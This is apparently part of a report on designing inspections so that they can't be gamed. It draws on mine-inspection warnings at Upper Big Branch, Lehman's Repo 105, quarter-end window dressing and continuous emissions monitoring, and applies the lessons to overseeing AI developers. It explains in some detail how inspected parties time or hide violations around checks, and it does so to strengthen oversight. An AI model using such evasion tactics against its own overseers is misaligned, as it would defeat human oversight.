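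To judge such a trial, the overseer needs a measure that the inspected party can't see. Sernapesca's inspectors found illegal hake at 11 percent of the stalls they inspected, about a third of the mystery shoppers' rate. The agency's own reports would have made it look far more successful than it was. The researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had sold to the shoppers, in order to protect the vendors' privacy. This also helped the measurement, because if a sale to a stranger had led to a fine, vendors would soon have become wary of strangers, and the shoppers would have missed hake that was still on sale.

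## Keeping an unannounced inspection unannounced

Keeping a randomly drawn date secret stops the inspected party from planning around it weeks ahead, but they can still act between the inspectors' arrival and the inspection itself. In a coal mine that gap can be half an hour or more, and the record of American mine inspection shows in detail how people use it.

### The ban on advance notice

Before 1977, people in the American coalfields often called a mine to say that inspectors were on their way, according to *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022). Congress responded in the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act) by banning advance notice of an inspection to any person. The same provision, in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the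 Department of Labor, to fully inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice.

Mines that release a lot of methane also get spot inspections "at irregular intervals." A mine that releases more than a million cubic feet a day must have at least one every five working days. Because the law sets only a minimum, inspectors can return within the same five days, so a mine that has just been inspected can't assume it is clear until the next period. The full inspections are easier to anticipate because MSHA does one each quarter.

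### The warning system at Upper Big Branch

Upper Big Branch was an underground coal mine in West Virginia run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. On 5 April 2010, a methane fire there led to a coal dust explosion that killed 29 miners, the worst American coal mine disaster in 40 years. MSHA's investigators interviewed 269 people, and *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion* (Page, Watkins and colleagues) describes how word of an inspection spread.

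Security guards alerted the mine as soon as inspectors came onto the property. One former worker said the call went out when the inspectors reached a bridge at Montcoal. Dispatchers then warned foremen and miners by radio or mine phone. Several dispatchers testified that upper management had told them to do this, and that there would be consequences if they didn't.

Crews used the time to make quick improvements. They hung ventilation curtains more tightly, and managers redirected air to the section where the inspector was heading. That air came from other parts of the mine where people were working, so conditions there got worse during the inspection. If a crew couldn't fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped production, and the inspector saw an idle section.

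In the five quarters before the explosion, inspectors logged about 2,070 hours at the mine on regular inspections and wrote more than 500 citations. They also made 40 spot inspections. In fiscal year 2009, MSHA issued more orders for "unwarrantable failure," a category that indicates greater negligence, at Upper Big Branch than at any other American coal mine. But every visit started at the same gate, so more visits didn't remove the warning.

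A warning helps a crew most with problems it can fix fast, such as poor airflow. Coal dust is harder to deal with, because miners have to cover it with crushed rock throughout the tunnels to stop it from burning. After the explosion, investigators took 1,803 dust samples, and more than 78 percent fell short of the legal standard. A crew with a few minutes' notice could spread crushed rock near the inspector's route, but not through the whole mine. An inspector who expects a warning should spend more time on conditions that take days to fix, and in places away from the obvious route.

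Nobody can know whether truly unannounced inspections would have prevented the explosion. Page and colleagues identify the root cause as the company's unlawful policies and practices, and the warnings were only one of these. Massey also kept two sets of books and left some hazards out of the set inspectors could read. Surprise inspections do little against this kind of deception because the records are false all year.

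The Mine Act also lets miners expose such things by demanding an immediate inspection, and MSHA must keep their names from the operator. At Upper Big Branch, miners feared for their jobs, and MSHA received no safety complaints from them in roughly the four years before the 2010 explosion.

MSHA (2012) also reviewed its own enforcement and concluded that advance notice had let foremen correct violations before inspectors got underground. By early 2013, four investigations had found that Massey concealed problems through an elaborate scheme that included the warning system, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Ex-mine official sentenced in Upper Big Branch case*.

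### Who was convicted

Giving advance notice is a crime under the Mine Act, but the maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine or six months in prison. In the most serious cases, prosecutors used other laws.

- **Hughie Elbert Stover**, the head of security, told investigators that he would have fired any guard who gave notice. In fact he had instructed guards to give it, and he had someone throw away thousands of pages of security documents. A jury convicted him of making false statements and obstructing the investigation, and a judge sentenced him to three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (2012).
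- **Gary May**, a superintendent, pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede MSHA. He admitted giving warnings, often in code phrases, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced to Prison* (2013) reports. His sentence was 21 months.
- **Donald Blankenship**, Massey's chief executive, got one year in prison and a $250,000 fine for conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards. This was a misdemeanor, and the jury acquitted him of the felony charges, according to the Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017).

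The investigation led to five convictions. Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey, also agreed to a settlement of more than $200 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. Blankenship later tried to have his conviction overturned because prosecutors had withheld documents. In 2021, an appeals court agreed that prosecutors had improperly withheld them, but found no reasonable probability that the documents would have changed the verdict (Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021) has a summary).

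The prosecutions didn't stop advance notice of inspections elsewhere. ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on* describes a later case at another West Virginia mine, where a truck driver reportedly announced the inspectors over CB radio.

### Thirty-five minutes in Kentucky

In April 2012, MSHA inspectors went to the Paradise No. 9 mine in Kentucky after an anonymous complaint. The mine had two entrances about six miles apart, and the inspectors sent a team to each. At one, they told the dispatcher not to tell anyone underground that they were there. At the other, an inspector picked up a mine phone and heard a miner ask, "do we have any company outside?" and the dispatcher answer that he thought so.

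The mine's operator argued that this wasn't notice of an inspection. Ten years later, it lost its appeal in *KenAmerican Resources, Inc. v. United States Secretary of Labor*, decided by Judge White (2022). The penalty was $18,742.

The inspector testified that it took about 35 minutes to get from the surface to the working areas. In that time a miner could hang a ventilation curtain, bolt the roof and clean up loose coal. The dispatcher could give the visit away without answering the question, because the inspectors had arrived in the middle of a shift and he had to call for a car to take them down. Anyone on the mine's phone system could hear the call.

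If a crew is warned that inspectors are coming, the inspectors can catch a violation in progress only if hiding it takes longer than their journey. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes to hide a missing curtain, and inspectors need 35 minutes to reach it. If someone always warns the crew as the inspectors set out, they will never catch the violation, however many visits the agency makes and however randomly it picks the dates. The agency has to cut the journey to less than 20 minutes, stop the warning or find evidence that will still be there when the inspectors arrive.

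### Hospitals during inspection weeks

People can also improve their conduct once inspectors arrive. American hospitals need accreditation, and the Joint Commission, the largest accrediting body, inspects without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, using records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans.

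Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). For the roughly 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks, that amounts to about 290 fewer deaths, with an interval from about 25 to 540. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the drops in the shuffled data.

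The patients and the number of admissions were similar in both periods, so staff probably worked differently while inspectors were watching. The data don't show what they changed. Even a surprise visit can therefore make normal conduct look better than it is. Records from the week before the visit are better evidence of normal conduct than anything staff do in front of the inspectors.

### What the California experiment measured

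The best-known evidence for random inspection doesn't settle whether surprise helps. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection by Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

Random selection mattered because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. A factory inspected after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year anyway, and a simple comparison would attribute the drop to the inspection. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparison studies can be highly inaccurate for this kind of reason.

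Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had about 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no discernible harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

Random selection was only the research method, so the benefit could have come from fines, advice or the repairs that inspectors ordered, all of which an announced inspection can also provide. The improvement also appeared in injury records after the visit, when no inspector was there to deceive. To measure the value of surprise, a regulator would have to pick workplaces at random, tell half of them the inspection date, and compare injuries in the two groups.

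### How other inspectors arrange surprise

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has to work in countries that control their own borders. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at places that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections, chosen by random sampling, without notice. Even then, where practicable, it tells the state roughly when to expect inspections.

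The Additional Protocol lets inspectors who are already at a site ask to see other buildings there on two hours' notice. States that sign it must also issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so they don't have to reveal each trip in advance by applying for a visa.

At plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, inspectors can ask for unannounced access to the halls where the machines run, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. This gives the operator some time to cover commercially secret equipment, but rearranging the pipework to hide the production of weapons-grade uranium should take longer. Other overseers could set time limits the same way, allowing enough time for legitimate preparation but not enough to hide a violation.

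The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had more trouble keeping its foreign inspections unannounced. Its visits to American drug plants are nearly always unannounced, but the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that foreign plants could get up to 12 weeks' notice. In May 2025, the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, building on pilot programs in India and China. Keeping these visits secret depends on practical arrangements such as translation. The Accountability Office found that FDA inspectors sometimes relied on the plant to supply a translator, which they could not arrange without telling the plant they were coming.

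Clothing brands and retailers that audit their suppliers' factories often use a compromise called a semi-announced audit. The factory knows the auditors will come within a period of several weeks, but not on which day. Managers have time to collect documents, but to look compliant they would have to send underage workers home or stop illegal overtime for weeks instead of one day. Semi-announced audits offer little protection against false timesheets, which a factory can prepare in advance for any date. Auditors can check the timesheets against evidence the factory didn't write for them, such as production records or interviews away from the site.

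### Planning the visit

Each person who knows the date beforehand can give it away. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the date stays secret about 90 percent of the time when five people know it and about 55 percent of the time when 30 do. An agency can limit how many people know by booking cars and hotels for a region instead of a specific site, and by telling inspectors their destination on the morning of the inspection.

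The leak may be inside the agency. When May pleaded guilty, he testified that the warnings started with MSHA inspectors coming onto the property and that "sometimes they would tell us," according to Mining Monthly. Federal prosecutors began looking into whether officials had tipped off Massey. An agency can check for leaks by comparing visits that few staff knew about with visits that many knew about. If sites look much cleaner when more staff knew, someone on the staff may be warning them.

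Some people have to know once the inspectors arrive. The Mine Act gives the operator and the miners the right to send a representative along on an inspection, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that somebody has to tell those representatives. The inspectors can ask for the representatives by name and keep them in sight until everyone sets off.

Inspectors should record when they reached the gate and when they first saw the working area. If a site that normally lets them through in ten minutes takes 50 one day, they should ask for an explanation. They should also avoid revealing where they are going for as long as possible. At Upper Big Branch, managers could send extra air to one section because they knew where the inspector was going. Two inspectors measuring two sections at the same time would have made this much harder, since the extra air for one section came from the other.

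On arrival, inspectors should first secure whatever can be changed fastest. In a mine, this means the phone line and the ventilation controls. In an office, it may be message logs and the recent history of settings, which inspectors should copy before the opening meeting. Unannounced reviews of AI developers, which Charnock and colleagues list as one option, would face the shortest warning times, because an engineer can change a setting in seconds.

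If a process stops just as inspectors arrive, they should either wait for it to restart or return later. Upper Big Branch kept reports of when and why production stopped. An overseer with a year of such reports could compare the stoppages with inspectors' arrival times, as Zou compared pollution with the monitoring calendar.

Surprise inspections also have drawbacks. The one person who understands a system may be on holiday, or a production line that runs twice a week may be idle. Unexpected visitors to a dangerous site need escorts and transport, which takes people away from their work. The overseer has to keep staff on call, as the fisheries agency did in Chile. Frequent surprise visits may also make people more guarded with inspectors, and this can outweigh the benefit of surprise if the overseer depends on staff to explain a complicated system.

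### Uniforms or plain clothes

An inspector who looks like everyone else gives no warning. On Swiss regional buses, where passengers board without showing a ticket, inspectors usually work out of uniform but sometimes wear one. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) analyzes 178,686 inspection records for 2025 from PostAuto, the country's largest regional bus operator.

Plainclothes inspectors caught 0.61 fare evaders an hour and uniformed ones 0.41. Part of this difference arose because inspectors wore uniforms more often on lines with more season-ticket holders. After the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of each line and for earlier inspections, wearing a uniform reduced the number caught by 0.156 an hour, about 26 percent of the average.

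This is an argument for plain clothes if the aim is to catch people. The missing evaders may have bought a ticket when they saw the uniform, in which case it deterred them from evading the fare, or they may have got off and ridden free on the next bus, and the data don't show which. Inspectors checked about as many passengers an hour either way, which suggests that the difference comes from passengers' behavior rather than the inspectors' speed.

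The researchers also had an algorithm choose the better type of inspection for each situation, and it chose plain clothes in 91.8 percent of cases. But they had set it to maximize the number of evaders caught per hour. An operator that wants more people to pay could reasonably choose differently, especially since the study doesn't measure whether passengers who see a uniform today are more likely to buy a ticket tomorrow. Uniforms were also not assigned at random, so the result depends on statistical adjustment, and only about 7 percent of the observations were uniformed inspections.

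Some of PostAuto's ticket inspections cover every bus door at once so that nobody can slip away. These caught slightly fewer fare evaders per hour of staff time than ordinary inspections, probably because they need more staff and more waiting. Covering every door can still be worth the extra staff time when a single escape would be serious.

Covert inspection is best for finding out how people normally behave, as the mystery shoppers did in Chile's fish markets, while visible inspection is better at stopping a violation on the spot. An overseer can use both, as long as it doesn't compare their results as if they measured the same thing. If an agency switches from plain clothes to uniforms and finds fewer violations, it has no reason yet to think that conduct has improved when uniformed inspectors are absent.

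### When to give notice

The Mine Act allows advance notice only when health officials are visiting to collect information, for example on the causes of diseases among miners, and not to check compliance. On these visits, officials need records and people to be available, and the mine has less to gain from hiding things.

Notice is also better when an inspection can't work without preparation, as when a test requires a machine to be running or a specialist to operate it. An emergency drill involving dangerous equipment may be safer if some of the people in charge know about it beforehand.

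For everything else, a useful test of whether to announce an inspection is how long a repair will last after the inspectors leave. If a factory replaces its faulty wiring because auditors are coming in March, the wiring is still safe in April, so the announcement itself has led to a lasting improvement. A ventilation curtain put up for an inspection, however, can be taken down within an hour. An overseer with both kinds of problem can announce a long visit to check the wiring, then return without notice a few weeks later to check the curtains.

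## Replacing single dates with averages and continuous presence

Surprise doesn't help when a check relies on a figure that the inspected party reports for a fixed date. Banks report many such figures, including the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital (roughly, the owners' money) divided by its total assets. Suppose the law requires 4 percent, and a bank has $38 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets. Its ratio is only 3.8 percent. On the last day of the quarter it sells $50 billion of bonds and repays debt with the money, which raises the ratio to 38/950, or 4 percent. The next morning it borrows again and buys the bonds back. A supervisor who reads only the quarter-end figure sees a bank that complies, although it broke the rule on the other 89 days.

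All four conditions for timing are easy to meet here. Everyone knows the date years ahead, bonds sell quickly, the supervisor never sees the figures for other days, and shrinking for one day costs little.

### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a version of this before it went bankrupt in September 2008. The examiner in the bankruptcy case, Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, traced how it worked. Lehman relied on repos (repurchase agreements), in which a firm hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon at a slightly higher price. A repo is in effect a short loan, so the firm normally keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records the debt. Lehman's version, called Repo 105, went like this:

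1. Shortly before the quarter ended, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash and agreed to buy them back, usually after seven to ten days.
2. Because it had put up more collateral than usual, it booked the deal as a sale. The bonds left its balance sheet, and it recorded no debt.
3. It used the cash to pay off other debts.
4. It reported its quarter-end figures.
5. A few days into the new quarter it borrowed money, repaid the cash with interest and took the bonds back.

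Booking the deal as a sale replaced bonds with cash on Lehman's balance sheet and left its size unchanged. The balance sheet shrank when Lehman used the cash to repay debt.

Investors were watching Lehman's net leverage, its net assets divided by its tangible equity. Unlike with the leverage ratio, a higher figure means more risk.

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Without Repo 105 |
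|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's quarter-end leverage fell by about four points over these months whether or not Repo 105 is counted, so the improvement was real. But Repo 105 made each reported level nearly two points lower than it should have been. In its working papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 as material.

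Some former employees told Valukas that the deals were a way to raise money, but Lehman could have raised it more cheaply through ordinary repos, with the same securities and mostly the same partners. One manager who needed another $2 billion off the balance sheet in February 2008 wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." No American law firm would confirm that the deals counted as sales, so Lehman ran them through its London subsidiary, relying on a legal opinion under English law.

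Lehman's main trouble was property and loans that it couldn't sell without heavy losses. It tried to put less liquid assets into Repo 105 too, but nobody would take them. So it moved the bonds that were easy to sell and kept the assets that worried the market. When a total improves, an overseer should ask which part of it changed.

Lehman had an internal guideline that its month-end use of Repo 105 should not exceed 120 percent of the daily average. Lehman didn't follow it, and Valukas thought the guideline's only purpose was to keep the quarter-end spike from attracting attention. A supervisor with the daily figures could have used the same comparison to detect the spike in seconds.

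Valukas left open whether the deals met the accounting standard. He concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against some of Lehman's officers and its auditor, but he did not decide whether they were liable. Lehman had also told investors in its accounts that it treated all repos as borrowing, so the case was partly one of misreporting, which changing the reporting date would not have fixed.

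### Shrinking for the quarter-end without hiding anything

Banks can tidy their accounts for a reporting date, a practice known as window dressing, without using Lehman's accounting. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) studied daily borrowing from July 2008 to July 2014 in the American tri-party repo market, where a custodian bank handles the cash and collateral for both sides. Foreign banks' dealers appeared to sell assets before the quarter ended and buy them back afterwards, though Munyan found no sign that they had promised to buy them back. The sales were real and the reported figures were correct for the day, so the practice was presumably lawful in most cases.

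On the last day of an average quarter, the whole market was $169 billion, or about 10 percent, below its usual level. That drop was more than twice the $76 billion fall during the 2008 crisis.

| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Typical borrowing | Change on last day of quarter | Change at other month-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $856 billion | −$151 billion (18%) | None |
| Japan | $43 billion | −$8.8 billion (20%) | None |
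| United States | $725 billion | −$11 billion (1.5%), not significant | +$7 billion, weak evidence |

European dealers' borrowing was already $48 billion below its usual level on the fifth-to-last trading day of the quarter and $97 billion below on the second-to-last. About $89 billion came back on the first day of the new quarter.

A fall in borrowing at quarter-end doesn't by itself show that banks were trying to make their accounts look better. Lenders might have caused it, for instance if money market funds needed their cash back to repay their own investors. Comparing American and foreign dealers gives stronger evidence, because both borrowed in the same market on the same days and a general shortage of cash should have hit both. But American banks had to report their average for the quarter as well as the last-day figure, while foreign banks reported only the last-day figure. The American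 estimate is imprecise, but even the largest fall within its margin of error is about 5 percent, far less than the 18 percent fall for European banks.

Munyan also checked whether the lenders were the ones pulling out. Before September 2013, money market funds were left with about $20 billion at each quarter-end that they couldn't invest anywhere, which is hard to explain if they were choosing to lend less. The pattern held among dealers that borrowed from the same lender. A foreign dealer's leverage in the previous quarter strongly predicted how much it cut its borrowing. Zou found a similar link between timing and stakes in polluted counties.

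Countries differ in more than their reporting dates, as Munyan acknowledges, and those differences may explain part of the gap. Egelhof, Martin and Zinsmeister write in *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market*, a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, that Japanese banks report leverage for the last day of the quarter, as euro area and Swiss banks do. Yet they note little change in Japanese borrowing at quarter-end. A fall of $9 billion, a fifth of what Japanese dealers borrowed in Munyan's data, may have gone unnoticed because it would barely show on a chart that grouped those dealers with other banks. A stronger test would follow one country's banks through a switch from last-day figures to averages.

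Earlier studies had found only a mild effect, or none. Munyan's explanation is that they used quarterly figures or looked only at American banks.

To shrink, the dealers sold bonds issued by government-backed mortgage agencies, then bought them back a few days later. This also hurt other people, because the market for those bonds worked noticeably worse at quarter-end.

### How large banks are scored

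A similar problem affects the rules for global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calculates a score for each bank from data for a single date, the end of its financial year. A bank with a higher score may have to hold more capital. A bank near a threshold therefore gains from looking smaller or simpler on that date.

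The committee's researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing by these banks, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives. Three industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the committee lacked robust evidence. Window dressing is hard to measure at year-end because business slows then anyway, and by the researchers' own estimate, about half of the contractions had other causes.

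Banks whose financial years end in other months could help show why banks shrink at year-end. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) uses mostly data for 31 December 2024, but the Canadian banks reported for 31 October and the Japanese banks for 31 March. If banks shrink to lower their scores, Canadian banks should do so in October and Japanese banks in March, while a seasonal lull would affect all of them in December. But banks may also shrink to impress investors in their annual accounts, which fall on the same dates. The evidence for score-lowering would be stronger if banks close to a threshold shrank the most.

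The Basel Committee considered replacing the year-end figure with an average. It asked whether banks should average month-end, quarter-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. On 16 October 2026 the committee published its final amendments against window dressing, together with a consultation on the wider scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026). The consultation followed a review of the method's governance and transparency that central bank governors had endorsed in March (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). The committee's decisions have no legal force, so each country still has to write the amendments into its own rules.

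Better data cost banks money, and regulators are also trying to limit which banks have to supply them. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the size threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of banks with additional reporting duties by 60 percent.

The United States may change its own version. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed recalibrating the extra capital these banks hold, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). The proposal would replace the 31 December figure with daily or monthly averages, according to *Basel III Endgame*, a commentary by the consultancy Onepoint.

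From April 2027, Indian banks must meet a minimum leverage ratio "at all times" but will still calculate it at the end of each quarter, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. They may use daily or monthly averages instead if the central bank approves. A bank that shrinks its balance sheet at quarter-end has no reason to ask for approval, so the banks that choose averaging will mostly be those that don't do this.

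### What averaging changes

The bank with $1,000 billion of assets could meet its 4 percent requirement by selling $50 billion of bonds for one day. Under a daily average over a 90-day quarter, the same sale counts for only one ninetieth as much:

(89 × 1,000 + 950) / 90 ≈ 999.4.

The average falls by about $0.6 billion and the ratio stays at 3.8 percent. To bring the average down to $950 billion in a single day, the bank would have to sell $4,500 billion of assets, more than four times what it owns. It could instead sell $150 billion for 30 days, but that is a real change in its business for a third of the quarter, and the simplest option is to actually hold $950 billion throughout.

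Lehman would also have gained little under averaging. If it had held $50 billion in Repo 105 for ten days of a 90-day quarter and none on the other days, its average net leverage would have improved by about 0.2 points, compared with 1.8 points on those ten days.

An average of a few known dates gives much weaker protection.

| Figure reported for the year | Days on which the bank has to shrink |
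|---|---|
| Year-end | 1 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 4 |
| Average of month-ends | 12 |
| Daily average | 365 |

The foreign dealers in Munyan's data did not shrink at ordinary month-ends, when nobody was measuring them. If regulators started averaging month-end figures, some dealers would probably start shrinking then too. Where daily figures are too expensive, the regulator could pick a dozen dates at random after the year has ended and ask for the figures on those days. The bank would have to be able to produce any day's figure, but would have to check and submit only the dozen requested.

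### What an average can hide

Averaging reduces the weight of a dangerous day as much as that of a flattering one. A bank that borrows $100 billion on 89 days and $1,000 billion on one reports an average of $110 billion, yet it could fail if its lenders refused to renew the loans on that one day. A factory could likewise release enough gas in an hour to poison its neighbors while barely changing its yearly average.

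The overseer should therefore ask for the maximum as well as the average whenever a short peak can do harm. It also has to decide how often to measure, because an average of closing balances leaves out loans made and repaid within the day. In the market that Munyan studied, the custodian banks unwound repos every morning and lent the dealers money until the afternoon. An industry task force considered these loans a significant risk.

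Averages also let a party choose when to be careless. An AI developer that must review 5 percent of agent sessions over a quarter could review almost none in the busy weeks before a launch and catch up later. A weekly minimum would prevent this.

### Instruments that never stop

Continuous monitoring leaves no inspection date to plan around. Power plants in the EPA's Acid Rain Program monitor their emissions continuously and need an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emit in a year. A ton emitted in March requires the same allowance as a ton emitted in October, so a plant gains nothing by shifting emissions between months.

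Even with continuous monitoring, the instrument belongs to the plant. China requires similar monitors at its coal power plants, and in July 2014 it tightened their sulfur dioxide limits. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the readings with satellite data. The monitors showed a fall in emissions after the change, but the satellite data did not confirm it in the regions with the strictest limits. Satellites also detect pollution from other sources, so this doesn't prove that any particular plant falsified its readings. But the disagreement arose where plants had the most to gain from low readings, which is a good reason to inspect the monitors there.

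An accurate monitor can still miss pollution, as the one near Oxbow's kilns in Port Arthur did. An instrument in a smokestack at Tonawanda Coke would not have measured the gas that escaped through an unreported valve. Monitoring one outlet continuously can encourage a company to send its emissions through another, so the overseer needs a list of every outlet before deciding where to put the instruments.

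Even short outages can matter if the operator controls when they happen. A monitor that works 99 percent of the time is still off for about 88 hours a year, which is more than enough time for a short release. The overseer should compare the timing of outages with the plant's own plans, just as gaps in air quality data can be compared with the dates of pollution alerts.

### Inspectors who stay

Some overseers keep people on site instead. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking and meat production among the industries that already use on-site evaluation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Federal rules give them the same access as the plant's regular employees and forbid staff to announce an inspector's presence unless the inspector asks them to. In slaughterhouses, government inspectors examine the animals before slaughter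 and the carcasses afterwards, and producers can't sell the meat without their approval. Each of the largest American banks has its own team of examiners, who work on it all year.

Even resident inspectors are absent much of the time. A nuclear plant runs 168 hours a week. Two inspectors who each work 40 hours, with no overlap, are there for at most 80 of those hours, or 48 percent, and each can be in only one room at a time. If they always work the day shift, everyone at the plant knows that no inspector is there at night. Resident inspectors should therefore vary their hours for the same reason that visiting inspectors vary their dates.

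Continuous presence makes some kinds of timing harder. A crew can hang a curtain just before an inspector visits, but a resident inspector can return after lunch to see whether it is still up. Resident inspectors also learn what is normal and may notice when a machine sounds different or a meeting disappears from the calendar.

Inspectors stationed at a site may also get used to things that should worry them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nobody had timed the leak around inspections, and it had gone on for years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were stationed at the plant. A review by the commission concluded that both the commission and the operator had failed to follow up on the warning signs.

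Inspectors who work alongside the same staff every day may also start to accept their explanations too easily or hope for a job with them. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for evaluators who work inside AI developers, mainly to protect company secrets, but these would also make it harder for evaluators to move straight into a job at the company they inspected. Each rotation, however, loses some of the knowledge that made the resident useful. Pairing a resident with an occasional visitor from another site preserves more of that knowledge, and the visitor is more likely to notice oddities that everyone at the site has learned to ignore.

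Lehman shows that continuous presence achieves little when monitors don't ask the right questions. From March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York monitored the bank on site every day. Lehman's use of Repo 105 reached its highest quarter-end level, more than $50 billion, at the end of that May. Valukas found that the SEC's monitors and other government regulators knew nothing about it. Federal Reserve officials told him they would have wanted to know. The on-site monitors could have asked for daily balance sheets. In an internal email that May, the writer remarked that Lehman's balance sheet was larger during the month than at the end of it.

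Silicon Valley Bank failed for a different reason. It collapsed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. A dedicated team of Federal Reserve supervisors had covered it since 2021, though their attention was more constant than their presence. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it act quickly enough on those they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. More observation would have added to the findings that the bank was already slow to fix.

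Continuous data create the same difficulty. The market Munyan studied had 63 dealers and 14 classes of collateral, which makes 882 possible totals a day, or about 1.3 million over the 1,522 days he covered. The quarter-end dips are obvious once someone charts the market total. Before paying for more data, an overseer should decide who will look at them, what would count as a warning and how to respond to one.

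Inspection also burdens the inspected party. Its staff have to answer questions, find documents and escort people through sensitive areas. On-site evaluators come across more confidential information than visitors do, including information unrelated to the inspection.

### When continuous coverage is worth its price

Random checks must be very frequent when traces disappear quickly. For a 95 percent chance of catching an act while its trace lasts, the overseer must average three checks per trace lifetime, assuming a check never misses a trace that is still there.

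| Trace lasts | Random checks needed per year |
|---|---|
| 30 days | About 36 |
| 1 day | About 1,100 |
| 1 hour | About 26,000 |

Suppose a random check costs $1,000 and a continuous monitor costs $200,000 a year, as much as 200 checks. If an act leaves a trace for less than about five and a half days, the monitor is the cheaper way to get a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the trace lasts a month, 36 checks a year give the same chance for $36,000.

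But deterrence often needs much less than a 95 percent chance of detection. If violators who get caught lose more than 100 times what they gain from the violation, a 1 percent chance is about enough. When the trace lasts one day, that takes about four random checks a year instead of 1,100. If penalties are heavy and the inspected party responds to them, the overseer can usually leave most days unwatched. Continuous coverage is worth more when penalties don't work, or when a single act does damage that no penalty can repair.

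Continuous monitoring also has to measure the harm itself or something closely tied to it, and somebody has to be able to act on the result in time. Slaughterhouse inspection meets both requirements because the inspector examines the carcass that people will eat and can keep it from leaving the plant. A camera in a reactor's control room does much less if nobody watches the recording until the following month. It then only gives the overseer a longer record to review, and keeping the reactor's existing records for longer may achieve the same thing for less money.

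Even a good continuous monitor needs occasional checks. The overseer can arrive unannounced with a second instrument and compare the readings, or pass a known sample through the monitor and see whether it registers. A few such visits a year cost little compared with the monitor, and they are the main protection against inaccurate readings in a record that has no gaps.

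## Overseeing AI developers before and after release

Outsiders have mostly checked frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, in the few weeks before release. By then the developer has often been using the model for a while, and the developer keeps changing it after release. These checks therefore cover only a small part of the time the model is in use.

Training comes first and can take months. In a late stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Its staff may use a promising checkpoint before the public hears of it, to write code, run experiments or help train and monitor other models. The tests before release come next, then the release, then updates to the model's tools, training and safeguards.

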